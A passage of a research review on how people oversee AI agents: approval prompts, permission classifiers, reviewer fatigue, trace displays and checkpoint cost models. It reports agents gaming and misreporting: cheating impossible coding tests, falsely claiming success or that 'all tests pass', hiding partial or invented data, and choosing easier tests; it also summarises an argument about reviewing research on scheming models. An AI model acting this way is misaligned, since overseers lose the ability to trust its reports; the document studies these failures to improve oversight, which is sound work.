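A rejection rate doesn't measure accuracy, because it depends on how many requests deserve rejection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A person who rejects exactly those 10 has a 1% rejection rate and makes no mistakes, while someone who rejects 30 at random has a 3% rate and will probably miss all 10. The study of 1,053 testers could measure accuracy because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

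For the same reason, the 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they judge them well. The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* did not judge plans well. A user may also reject a sound plan just to add a request.

The 3% figure also leaves out people who no longer see the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

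### Whether an action is safe and whether the work is worthwhile

A classifier can often learn which actions are dangerous. Wiping a live database is harmful in almost any project, and developers can collect and label examples of such actions. Claude Code's classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block, including irreversible losses and changes to shared resources. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. A quick check lets most actions through, and the classifier reasons at length only about the rest.

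Determining what the user has authorised is harder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three coding tools on tasks with a definite set of permitted targets, such as the jobs the agent could cancel. The checkers did better when told explicitly what the agent could act on. Naming the permitted targets in the brief could therefore help the checker as well as the agent.

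Whether the work is heading in a worthwhile direction depends on what the person wants to learn or make. The same experiment can be essential to one project and pointless in another. Someone approving each command in the sea-temperature project might have had no safety reason to stop the study on synthetic data.

A person can read and approve every request without checking whether the work as a whole is going in the right direction. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because the user can review them through version control. This is a sensible safety rule, but an agent can spend a whole night making such edits to a report that answers the wrong question.

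Refusing a request without explanation is also a poor way to direct an agent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, and the agent switched to another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. A refusal doesn't show whether the person objects to one command or to the whole approach, so the person needs to say which. Another interviewee asked an agent to change one project but gave it permission to edit the whole workspace, and it changed other projects as well.

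Automatic approval makes it more important to check the direction of the work separately. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode to run research agents overnight on tasks with a measurable score. Auto mode's classifier checks for danger and the score shows whether the work is improving, so an overnight run without a score needs a checkpoint.

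### Which approvals to keep

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a live service depends on. The expected-cost rule for questions helps to explain why, once it includes the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing £20,000 of damage. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of such mistakes saves £27 on average, which can justify a minute of attention. If the worst outcome is £5 of wasted computing, the same reviewer saves less than a penny. Catching 60% of the £20,000 mistakes would raise the average saving to £120, so it is also worth making requests easier to judge.

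The companies that Vorwerck describes keep manual approval for a few kinds of action. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when Claude works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack.

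People can also write rules in advance, but they may not want to commit to a decision that early. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the run. They blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, a smaller share than the group that approved every action individually. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, so the groups weren't fully randomised.

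High stakes alone don't seem to make people read more carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were also more likely to do this. However, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The survey can't show that inspecting changes caused the extra care, but the association is a reason to show approvers exactly what will change, who it will affect and whether anyone can undo it.

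## Reviewing what the agent brings back

Careful approvals can stop an agent from doing damage, but someone still has to decide whether the finished work is good. The argument for keeping a person involved assumes that people can recognise good work. Sometimes they can, at least when the error is obvious or they already know the problem well. Reviewers readily saw the wrong pictures on the copied websites. The experts in the shadow evaluations saw why the agents' evidence didn't answer the question, but they had already spent months on the same questions.

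### Work that people judge badly

The assumption fails for what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". A second and third reviewer will catch many random mistakes, but if reviewers share a bias, adding more of them only makes everyone more confident. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and asking more physicists would not have corrected the error.

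Their argument concerns a plan to have AI agents take over much of the research on whether the next AI model is safe. It assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, and it has five steps:

1. Before deploying a new model, developers need an estimate of the probability that it is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. To get one, researchers have to judge what indirect tests reveal and then combine many results. Both are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.
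3. People make systematic mistakes on these tasks. Agents that learn from people's judgements will therefore produce some work that looks right and isn't.
4. Human reviewers will miss many of these errors, probably more than they miss in human research.
5. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. Here, the first sign of one could be a dangerous model that is already in use.

The fourth step needs the most support. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers overlook. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce more research than anyone has time to read, and later work may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

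Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if reviewers combine them badly. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and would be wrong if it were false. If that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is at least 10%. A reviewer could miss this shared dependence even after checking every paper carefully.

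Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to train agents on a similar task that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. But nobody can confirm that it does without being able to judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, which splits a hard question into easier ones. For instance, a person judging a debate between two agents might need to settle only the point on which everything else depends. Some of the easier questions will still be matters of judgement, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that share assumptions. Better interfaces and more careful selection of reviewers would help, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they would be enough.

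The argument is a prediction, supported so far only by indirect evidence. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The fifth step also applies to few other kinds of work. If an agent's report on the four-day week is wrong, a six-month trial will probably reveal the error without too much harm.

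The earlier steps apply more widely, since a manager who knows little about statistics may also prefer a report that only looks rigorous. Asking several people doesn't guarantee a sound judgement. The experts in TASTE often disagreed, which shows that their judgements were noisy, but high agreement could have come from a shared bias.

A proposed experiment would measure this directly. Researchers would give non-experts either work that experts can grade or finished research that the model has never seen, then test whether a review method brings the non-experts closer to the right answer.

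### How reviewing agents affects the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that even good reviewers get worse the longer they oversee agents. One reason is that an agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. Another is that the user wants the agent to finish the work but also has to look for reasons to stop it.

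As the agent does more, the user loses *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is happening and what it means. Without practice, they may also lose the skill to spot mistakes. Both losses encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Yet the operator is there for the rare, difficult cases that demand the most skill. After a year of only reading agents' reports, a researcher who used to run every experiment by hand might no longer notice when a result looks too clean.

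Only some of the evidence comes from people who oversee agents. In interviews, experienced developers described shortcuts such as assuming an agent would follow its plan. Other developers have written that it is hard to stay engaged. The drop in blocked commands late in the Anthropic testers' sessions may be another sign of this difficulty.

The research on lost situation awareness comes mostly from studies of older automation, including studies of people who supervised several unmanned vehicles. Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence on fading skill largely from studies of other uses of AI, such as helping doctors during colonoscopies and helping people write essays with a chatbot. Skills may fade in the same way when people oversee research agents, but these studies don't show how quickly or how much.

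Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, though they have not measured it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired reviewers could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge a result, while people using an agent have to authorise a plan that is still unfolding, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This is plausible, but some users already seem to be adapting, since experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often.

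Contrary to the second objection, better explanations and logs will not solve the problem on their own, though Mitchell and colleagues agree that they are necessary. An explanation can make people trust a wrong answer, and no interface can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise.

The third objection to human oversight is that well-aligned agents won't need it. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on people's preferences tends to reward fluent and agreeable answers. Agents also serve people whose needs conflict, so even a very good agent will sometimes fail somebody.

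### What products show

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, surveyed 22 agent systems, including ChatGPT agent, Claude Code, Cursor and several research prototypes. They identified six common patterns:

- a visible sequence of the agent's thoughts, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over
- a "watch mode" that requires the user's presence on sensitive pages, such as a bank's
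- rules that the user can set, including when the agent must ask
- a memory that the user can read and edit
- an isolated environment for the agent's work.

Most of these patterns help people control an agent while it works. The main aid for judging a finished result is the visible sequence of the agent's steps, or *trace*. Feng and colleagues warn that too little detail in a trace undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the user. They also note that watch mode can require someone to be present but can't ensure that they pay attention.

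The survey covered features that regulators might require, so it may have left out some that help with review. It is also a year old. Still, it found that many developers voluntarily show an agent's thoughts, because this makes the product easier to use, while few show whether the isolated environment is still intact. Developers may also have little incentive to show records of abandoned work, since these make a product look less impressive.

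### What people miss when they read a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces help people find errors. It first checked the results of the Magentic-UI sessions with 12 people. Among the attempts that finished, people working with the agent got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

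In six sessions of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one, and only three of the participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two.

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge two wrong answers and one right one.

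| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | Each requirement, and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The displays came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' reasons are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart emphasised that process, but the errors were usually in how the agent carried out a single step. Others trusted an answer because it came with evidence.

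For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross marked each requirement, and clicking it led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one.

Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that the gain came from accepting more right answers, because people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Their confidence when accepting wrong answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The average time they took to correctly reject an answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds, though with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

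One likely reason is that the ticks followed the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly believed it had met still got a green tick. A checklist can therefore make the agent's mistake more convincing. The tests used questions with known answers, which should be easier to review than open-ended research.

### What an agent's own summary leaves out

Many people read only the agent's closing message and never open the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of the SWE-chat coding sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A model that saw just the message could reconstruct only about a fifth of the log, even in broad categories such as reading, editing and running commands.

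Any useful summary leaves out most of the agent's work. The typical session had 59 actions and a message with four claims. The larger problem is knowing which claims to trust. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but had not run any tests. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command that did this.

When an agent followed its plan, its message tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more the steps in its message resembled the plan rather than the log. The measure is coarse, and this pattern doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead or that their results were wrong. But a reviewer who checks a summary against the plan can be falsely reassured when the agent did something else.

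### Interfaces and routines that might help

*A log of decisions and abandoned paths* should show reviewers what a finished report leaves out. The *agent-native research artifact*, a file format for agents' research, records decisions, experiments and dropped directions. According to *From Prose to Properties* (2026), the format also labels which entries came from a person, which the model proposed and which the agent carried out.

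*XScientist* (2026) keeps bugs and discarded branches in the same kind of record. Without these entries, a reader can't tell whether the agent changed its measure halfway or dropped a comparison that had failed. In tests for *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), records of dead ends helped AI agents answer questions about failed approaches. That is encouraging, but the records may help human reviewers less, because people get tired of reading long logs.

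*Links from claims to raw results* should save a reviewer from searching a long trace for the evidence behind one sentence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points when its experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. If the claim links to the log, the reviewer can see the mismatch without reading the whole trace. When this idea was tested on people with the citation display, the results were mixed, partly because a link shows that evidence exists but not that it is sufficient. A claim such as "all tests pass" needs a link to the test run itself, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest flagging such claims when the log contains no such check.

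*Summaries by something other than the working agent* should give the reviewer another source on that agent's performance. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a separate program that records a session and has a second agent organise the record. The reviewer traces a conclusion back through its supporting steps to the original files and commands. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on an analysis of air-quality data and a coding task. They note that only the raw records are certain, because the second agent decides how to group and connect them.

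A second model can also accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the logs for 36, while their AI judge found support for 66. Having a different model write the summary therefore doesn't guarantee that it's accurate. The sample wasn't representative, so these figures don't show how often agents' claims are unsupported.

*Side-by-side comparison of branches* should show what difference a decision made. VibeTrace, the tool in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), lets a person return to an earlier point, give new instructions and see the old and new branches together. When one user's agent built a chat application without considering its visual style, the user created a branch in which the agent had to settle the design first. Experts tried the tool on their own projects, which is more realistic than most tests in this area, though such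 cases can't show whether they judged the results more accurately. Comparison is easiest when the branches have the same goal, and helps less with two lines of research that have produced different kinds of findings.

*Deliberate friction* is an extra step meant to make people think before they agree. A reviewer might write down what result they expect before opening the report, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Experiments with other AI tools suggest that this can reduce overreliance but may make people like the tools less. Mitchell and colleagues propose it for agents but did not test it. It probably works best at a few important points, since people can learn to click through a question as easily as an approval prompt.

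*Rotating reviewers* should limit fatigue and bring in someone who hasn't already accepted the agent's view of the project. The idea comes from jobs such as flying, where rules limit working hours, and is only a proposal for reviewing agents' work. A clear drawback in open-ended research is that a new reviewer doesn't know why the team chose its direction. One compromise is to keep the same person in charge of direction and have someone else check the evidence.

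Organisations can measure whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors, as airport security does with images of threats in X-ray scans. Someone who misses several may need a break or more training. A wrong number is much easier to plant than a poor choice of research question, so this would test only part of a reviewer's job. Organisations could also track how long people spend on each review, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to monitor staff for other purposes.

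### One week of research, presented in two ways

Suppose a company asks an agent to improve the software that flags urgent customer complaints. About 10% of complaints are urgent, and the aim is to catch more of them. After a week, the agent submits this summary:

> The new method classifies complaints with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the current software. It performed well across three departments. We also tried using customers' past complaints, but they did not help.

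A careful reviewer can find one serious problem here. Software that never flags anything would be right about the 90% of complaints that aren't urgent, so 91% is hardly an achievement. The summary gives little reason to suspect anything else. A record of the same week reveals much more:

| Day | Entry in the record | Error the reviewer can find |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Chose three of eight departments, all ones where the current software already did well | The test was too easy |
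| Tuesday | Cut the final test from 10,000 complaints to 500 to save time | The sample was small, and the summary didn't disclose it |
| Wednesday | Scored 14 versions on the final test and kept the best | The winning score was partly luck |
| Thursday | Switched to overall accuracy because the new version caught 40% of urgent complaints and the current one 70% | The new software is worse at its main job |
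| Friday | Tried past complaints once, but the run crashed because a file wouldn't open | The agent reported an untested idea as a failure |

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports errors similar to the first four in two automated research systems. One system chose easier tests more often when it could see the best previous scores. Both sometimes used only part of the data, or invented new data, without disclosing this in the papers they wrote.

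The researchers also gave each system five versions of a project and swapped the final test scores so that the weakest version appeared to have the best score. One system had never chosen that version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward.

Luo and colleagues measured how much a fuller record helps an AI auditor. When the auditor saw only the finished paper, it correctly judged whether a project had a particular flaw 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy improved most for projects that had leaked test data into training, from 46% to 80%. The researchers had planted some of the flaws. A person might not improve as much, because logs take people far longer to read.

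Even with the full record, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Half of the projects in the test had the flaw. If only 10 in 100 had it, the auditor would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag 27, and someone would have to look into all 35.

For the complaints project, the reviewer could start with the 91% figure and trace it back to Thursday's entry, which is enough on its own to justify rejecting the new software. But the reviewer would not find a mistake in the data that nobody had noticed by reading the summary or the record. If staff had marked complaints as urgent mainly because the customer sounded angry, the agent would have spent the week learning to detect anger rather than urgency. Someone who had answered complaints for years might recognise this from a few examples.

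## How much human input helps, and at which points

An hour of an experienced reviewer's time usually costs far more than an hour of an agent's. The last premise of the argument for keeping people involved is that the improvement is worth their time. Whether it is depends on how often they step in and at which points. A simple model can illustrate this.

### How far apart to put the checkpoints

Suppose a project consists of 20 judgement calls, such as which experiment to run next or which result to trust. The agent gets each call right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. At each checkpoint, a perfect reviewer checks all the work done since the previous checkpoint. If that work contains an error, the agent redoes all of it.

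A stretch of *k* calls has no errors with probability 0.95^k, so the agent needs 1 ÷ 0.95^k attempts at it on average. The whole project takes 20 ÷ 0.95^k calls, and the number of reviews is that figure divided by *k*.

| When the person reviews | Chance that a stretch has no errors | Average calls | Average reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 36% | 56 | 3 |
| Every ten calls | 60% | 33 | 3 |
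| Every five calls | 77% | 26 | 5 |
| Every call | 95% | 21 | 21 |

Reviewing after every five calls instead of only at the end adds about two reviews and saves 30 calls. Reviewing after every call adds another 16 reviews but saves only five more calls.

The best interval between reviews depends on what a review costs. Total cost is lowest with a review every four calls if a review costs as much as one call, and every ten calls if it costs as much as ten. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact formula for the best interval in a similar problem. It extends older work on how often a computer should save its progress in case it crashes, where the best interval grows roughly with the square root of the time a save takes. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, their forecasts picked the best interval at every checking cost they tried. A program did the checking, so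 the tests don't show how well the formula works with human reviewers.

Counting reviews also understates the effort that a single review at the end takes. That reviewer reads 56 calls' worth of work on average, while one who stops the agent every five calls reads 26. The extra checkpoints take time mainly because the reviewer has to get back into the project each time.

### When the assumptions fail

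Checkpoints save far more calls when the agent is less accurate. If each call is right 99% of the time, reviewing only at the end takes about 24 calls, so adding checkpoints can save at most four. At 80% accuracy, reviewing only at the end takes more than 1,700 calls, compared with 61 when the person reviews every five.

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) found a similar dependence on difficulty when it varied how many times an agent could fail before asking an expert for help. On an easy game task, crafting a wooden sword, the agent always succeeded with limits of up to five failures. On a harder one, crafting a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%, but success fell sharply when the limit was above three.

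Errors are also rarely spread evenly. Suppose all of the 64% risk of a faulty run comes from the first call, perhaps because the agent misreads the question, and the other 19 calls are always right. A person who reviews only the first call needs three reviews on average, the same as with reviews at the end, but the project takes 22 calls instead of 56. Moving reviews to the right place saves more than adding reviews does. *Sherlock* (2025) applies this idea to automated checks by identifying the steps of a workflow most likely to cause errors and checking only those.

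Missed errors change the result more. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the faulty stretches and never rejects a good one. The finished project is free of errors 53% of the time if they review only at the end, 58% if they review every five calls, and 59% if they review every call. If reviewing every call tires them so much that they catch only a fifth of the errors, the figure falls to 44%, which is worse than a single careful review at the end.

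Reviewers can also reject good work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about agents that damage correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. Rejecting bad work may not help if the agent repeats the same mistake on its next attempt. The reviewer then has to explain what is wrong. The model leaves out such explanations, as well as the suggestions that make up much of what people contribute to open-ended work.

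### Seven levels of involvement in AutoResearchClaw

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026) compares seven modes of human input in one system. The system, also called AutoResearchClaw, takes a research idea through 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the finished paper's citations. Its modes range from no human involvement to human approval of every stage. The comparison used ten machine-learning topics and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10, with 5 as the pass mark.

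| Mode | Where the input comes | Valid papers out of 10 | Average score of valid papers | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, paper draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
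| CoPilot | All six points in the two rows above | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight stages at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted input, as in CoPilot, "consistently outperforms" both full autonomy and step-by-step oversight. CoPilot did score best, but the "human" input was a script of expert interventions, with no live participants. The results therefore can't show whether real researchers would give equally good advice, how long they would take, or whether approving 23 stages would tire them.

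The comparison with Step-by-Step is particularly hard to interpret. The paper states that each mode received the same input at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step would have included CoPilot's advice and added mostly approvals. The proposed explanation is that the approvals added noise, but it isn't clear why a scripted approval would lower a paper's score by two points. The paper also gives two sets of intervention counts. CoPilot used about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step according to the results table (6 versus 23), but about two-thirds as many according to the text (19 versus 29).

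It is unclear from the description of the comparison who or what judged the papers. In the paper's one worked example, the scores come from the system's own quality check at stage 20, where CoPilot also received advice. If the same check scored all the papers, the advice may partly have helped CoPilot's papers satisfy that check. The samples are also small, so the difference between seven papers passing with CoPilot and five with Step-by-Step could easily be chance.

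In the worked example of useful advice, the topic was how to choose between models when there is little data, using different ways of splitting the data for testing. In the fully automatic run, all eight methods produced identical results with zero error, and the system wrote a paper about them anyway. The results were real measurements, so they passed the check for invented results. In the CoPilot run, the script included an instruction to verify that the methods gave different results and that the slowest one would fit the time limit. The resulting paper could compare nine methods and scored 8, while the paper from the automatic run scored 4.

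This advice is so specific to the failure that a researcher who didn't know what to expect might not have thought of it. Part of the remedy also doesn't require a person. In the automatic run, the software warned that the results were identical but the run continued, and a harness could have stopped it at that point.

More computing is another alternative to human input. When the fully automatic system ran three times on each of the same ten topics and only the best score counted, its average was 5.62, higher than every mode with human input except CoPilot. Keeping only the best score inflates the average, and only three papers passed, so a few high scores must account for much of it. But a run costs about $3 to $15, so two extra runs may cost less than an hour of a researcher's time.

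The gain from human input was also smaller in a separate test, in which AI reviewers scored experiments on 25 topics. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1, Full-Auto scored 0.596, and an older automatic system, AI Scientist v2, scored 0.419. Most of CoPilot's improvement over AI Scientist v2 therefore came from the new system's design.

The results give some support for a few well-placed interventions over none. They also suggest that more stops don't necessarily help, since Gate-Only, with three stops, and Step-by-Step, with 23, each produced five passing papers. They don't establish that CoPilot's six points are the right ones.

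With its *SmartPause* feature, AutoResearchClaw can also estimate its uncertainty at each stage and pause for the researcher when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where they often overrule it and proceeds without review at stages they nearly always approve.

SmartPause should direct the person's attention to the stages where it changes the work, but it assumes that approved work is good. If a tired researcher approves everything at the writing stage, SmartPause will learn to stop pausing there. Occasional random pauses, even at stages with a perfect approval record, would help reveal this. None of the seven modes tests SmartPause separately, so its effect is unknown.

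### Five minutes of conversation

Prolific's trial with Karpathy's loop involved a real researcher only briefly. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had 50 experiments to improve how a small language model was trained. Errors in the harness stopped five of them before they began. After eight hours, the final model scored 0.492 on agreement with GPT-4's preferences, slightly below the 0.500 that the untrained model gets by definition. One experiment had reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't reproduce it, and the loop had accepted the improvement after a single run without checking whether it was luck.

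The researcher then gave the same model access to the results in a new conversation and asked it to review them and propose something the loop hadn't tried. Claude suggested using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and using only examples in which GPT-4 had clearly preferred one reply. The first version with both changes scored 0.628, and a second with a larger set of added weights scored 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on this.

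In the blind comparisons by Prolific participants, these two versions beat the untrained model 66% and 60% of the time. Two versions from the autonomous loop won about 52% to 53% of the time, which could be chance.

The idea came from the agent rather than the researcher. The agent had listed LoRA among the directions to try next in its notes on the tenth experiment, but never tried it in the remaining 40. Nothing in the loop prompted it to look back over its work. A harness could do this by sending the same generic request every ten experiments, or whenever the score stops rising. Prolific suggests this but didn't test it. The new conversation also gave the model a fresh context and more freedom to change the method, so the wording of the request may not have made the difference.

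This was a single run on a single task, and Prolific has a business interest in showing that human input is valuable. However, almost anyone, or a timer, could have sent the message in the five-minute conversation, so the result is partly evidence against needing a person.

Other long runs show the same pattern. In *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for interpreting AI models, a research agent received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours. Four only restarted the loop after it ran out of context. The most important came nearly four hours into the run, when the agent was making only small adjustments and a person suggested trying radical approaches. The agent came up with the successful approach itself, and no human input pointed to any of its nine breakthroughs. When people encouraged it to test a method it had considered and set aside, the results supported its decision to set the method aside.

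Some of the help in that run was more specialised. People noticed that the graphics processors were mostly idle and rewrote the evaluation code, which made it five times faster. They also explained that one of the agent's proposals would break the rules of the task. A general reminder to take stock might not have led to the speedup or exposed the problem with the proposal.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes another small intervention when progress stalled. A person changed the brief to favour new structures over adjusting settings, and later required the agent to read its whole research log at the start of each session. Both instructions could become standing rules for the next project.

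Whether an automatic reminder would work as well probably depends on which agent carries it out. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that asking an agent to recheck its own work at the end brought limited gains for the extra cost. Review by a separate AI critic improved results by up to 9.5 percentage points on one coding benchmark and 6.6 on another, while adding at most 25% to the cost. These results come from checking coding work rather than searching for a new research direction, but they are still a reason to have a fresh agent take stock, and to call in a person if the score doesn't improve after that.

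### Runs in which guidance added little

Human guidance made much less difference in PaperClaw, a similar system that Ye, Liu and colleagues tested in June (*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, 2026). The text gives an autonomous paper and a paper with human guidance the same score, 7.0 out of 10, but the table gives the autonomous paper 6.5. The two papers scored the same for soundness and experimental rigour and differed most in clarity, at 7.1 and 8.0.

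This comparison can't settle the question, because the two papers were on different topics and a single AI judge scored them. Ye and colleagues argue that guidance helps mainly when an autonomous run stalls. Their evidence is another autonomous draft, which scored 3.0 because it contained no measured results. They don't report what happened when a person helped with that project, so the example doesn't show that a person can rescue a stalled run. Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, helping would take little of a person's time, because software can detect an empty results file and call someone.

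The same judge gave AutoResearchClaw's published example papers an average of 4.3, far below the 7.27 that CoPilot's papers received in that system's own comparison. Scores can't be compared across these studies because the papers and scoring rules were different, and each team's comparison favoured its own system.

*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because the versions with and without human advice began as the same run. In that run, agents trained a small language model to improve its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. After the sixth experiment, the best score was 23.33%. A human expert then reviewed the results and advised the main agent on what to try next. The score rose to 26.67% within 1.65 hours, while the original run, without the advice, stayed at 23.33% for the rest of its 12 hours.

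The exam has 30 problems, so the expert's advice raised the score from seven correct answers to eight, or by one on average if the scores combine several attempts. With just one continuation, that gain could easily be luck. In another test, removing the system's AI reviewers lowered its AIME score by three problems, from 23.33% to 13.33%, and its average across seven tasks by 9.82 percentage points. Those figures also seem to come from little more than a single run each, but they give no reason to think that the human advice mattered more than the AI review.

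A larger experiment, again without human participants, found more consistent gains. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write reports on 100 research questions, with and without the chance to ask for guidance. An agent could ask once while planning, three times during the research and once before writing. Another model answered, using a reference report that the agent couldn't see. The score measured how closely the agent's report matched that reference.

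Asking questions raised the average report score by 6.39 points out of 100. The weakest model gained 10.96 points and the strongest 3.37, perhaps because the weakest had more room to improve. But in 19.9% of cases the report got worse, even though the answers came from a source that knew exactly what the judge wanted. Real users know less about what they want, so their guidance could mislead an agent more often.

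### One-time help and repeated oversight

Counting interventions treats a correction that prevents a mistake for good the same as one that someone has to repeat every week. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, separate them in a simple equation:

**H = H_cap + H_run**

H, the total human effort, has two parts. H_cap is the effort that builds lasting capability, such as a correction that becomes a reusable instruction or program. This effort per project falls as more projects use that capability. H_run is the oversight that recurs with every new project, such as setting the goal and deciding between directions.

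Their harness carried out a study of copper-zinc alloys, which industry uses as catalysts for making methanol. The question was how molecules on the surface affect which metal moves there. Over several weeks, the agents made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times:

- Four interventions were technical fixes that became reusable skills. One stopped the agents from killing other people's jobs on shared computers, and another set a rule for discarding simulations in which the surface had rearranged itself.
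- One supplied the original research question.
- Two changed the goal during the project.
- Nine were approvals at decision points, such as which proposal to pursue or whether to extend the study to a second range of alloys.

By this count, the project needed 12 interventions of the recurring kind. None of the four technical problems came back after the fix, but this was a single project, so it doesn't show that the fixes will work in the next one. The protection for shared computers probably will, while the rule about rearranged surfaces may suit only this kind of material.

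The count also doesn't measure how much time people spent. Approving an experiment plan could take two minutes or two days, depending on how carefully the person reads it. Not every intervention was an improvement, either. One of the two changes of goal split the work into two papers, which the system later merged, but the final manuscript still referred to part of its own data as a "companion study".

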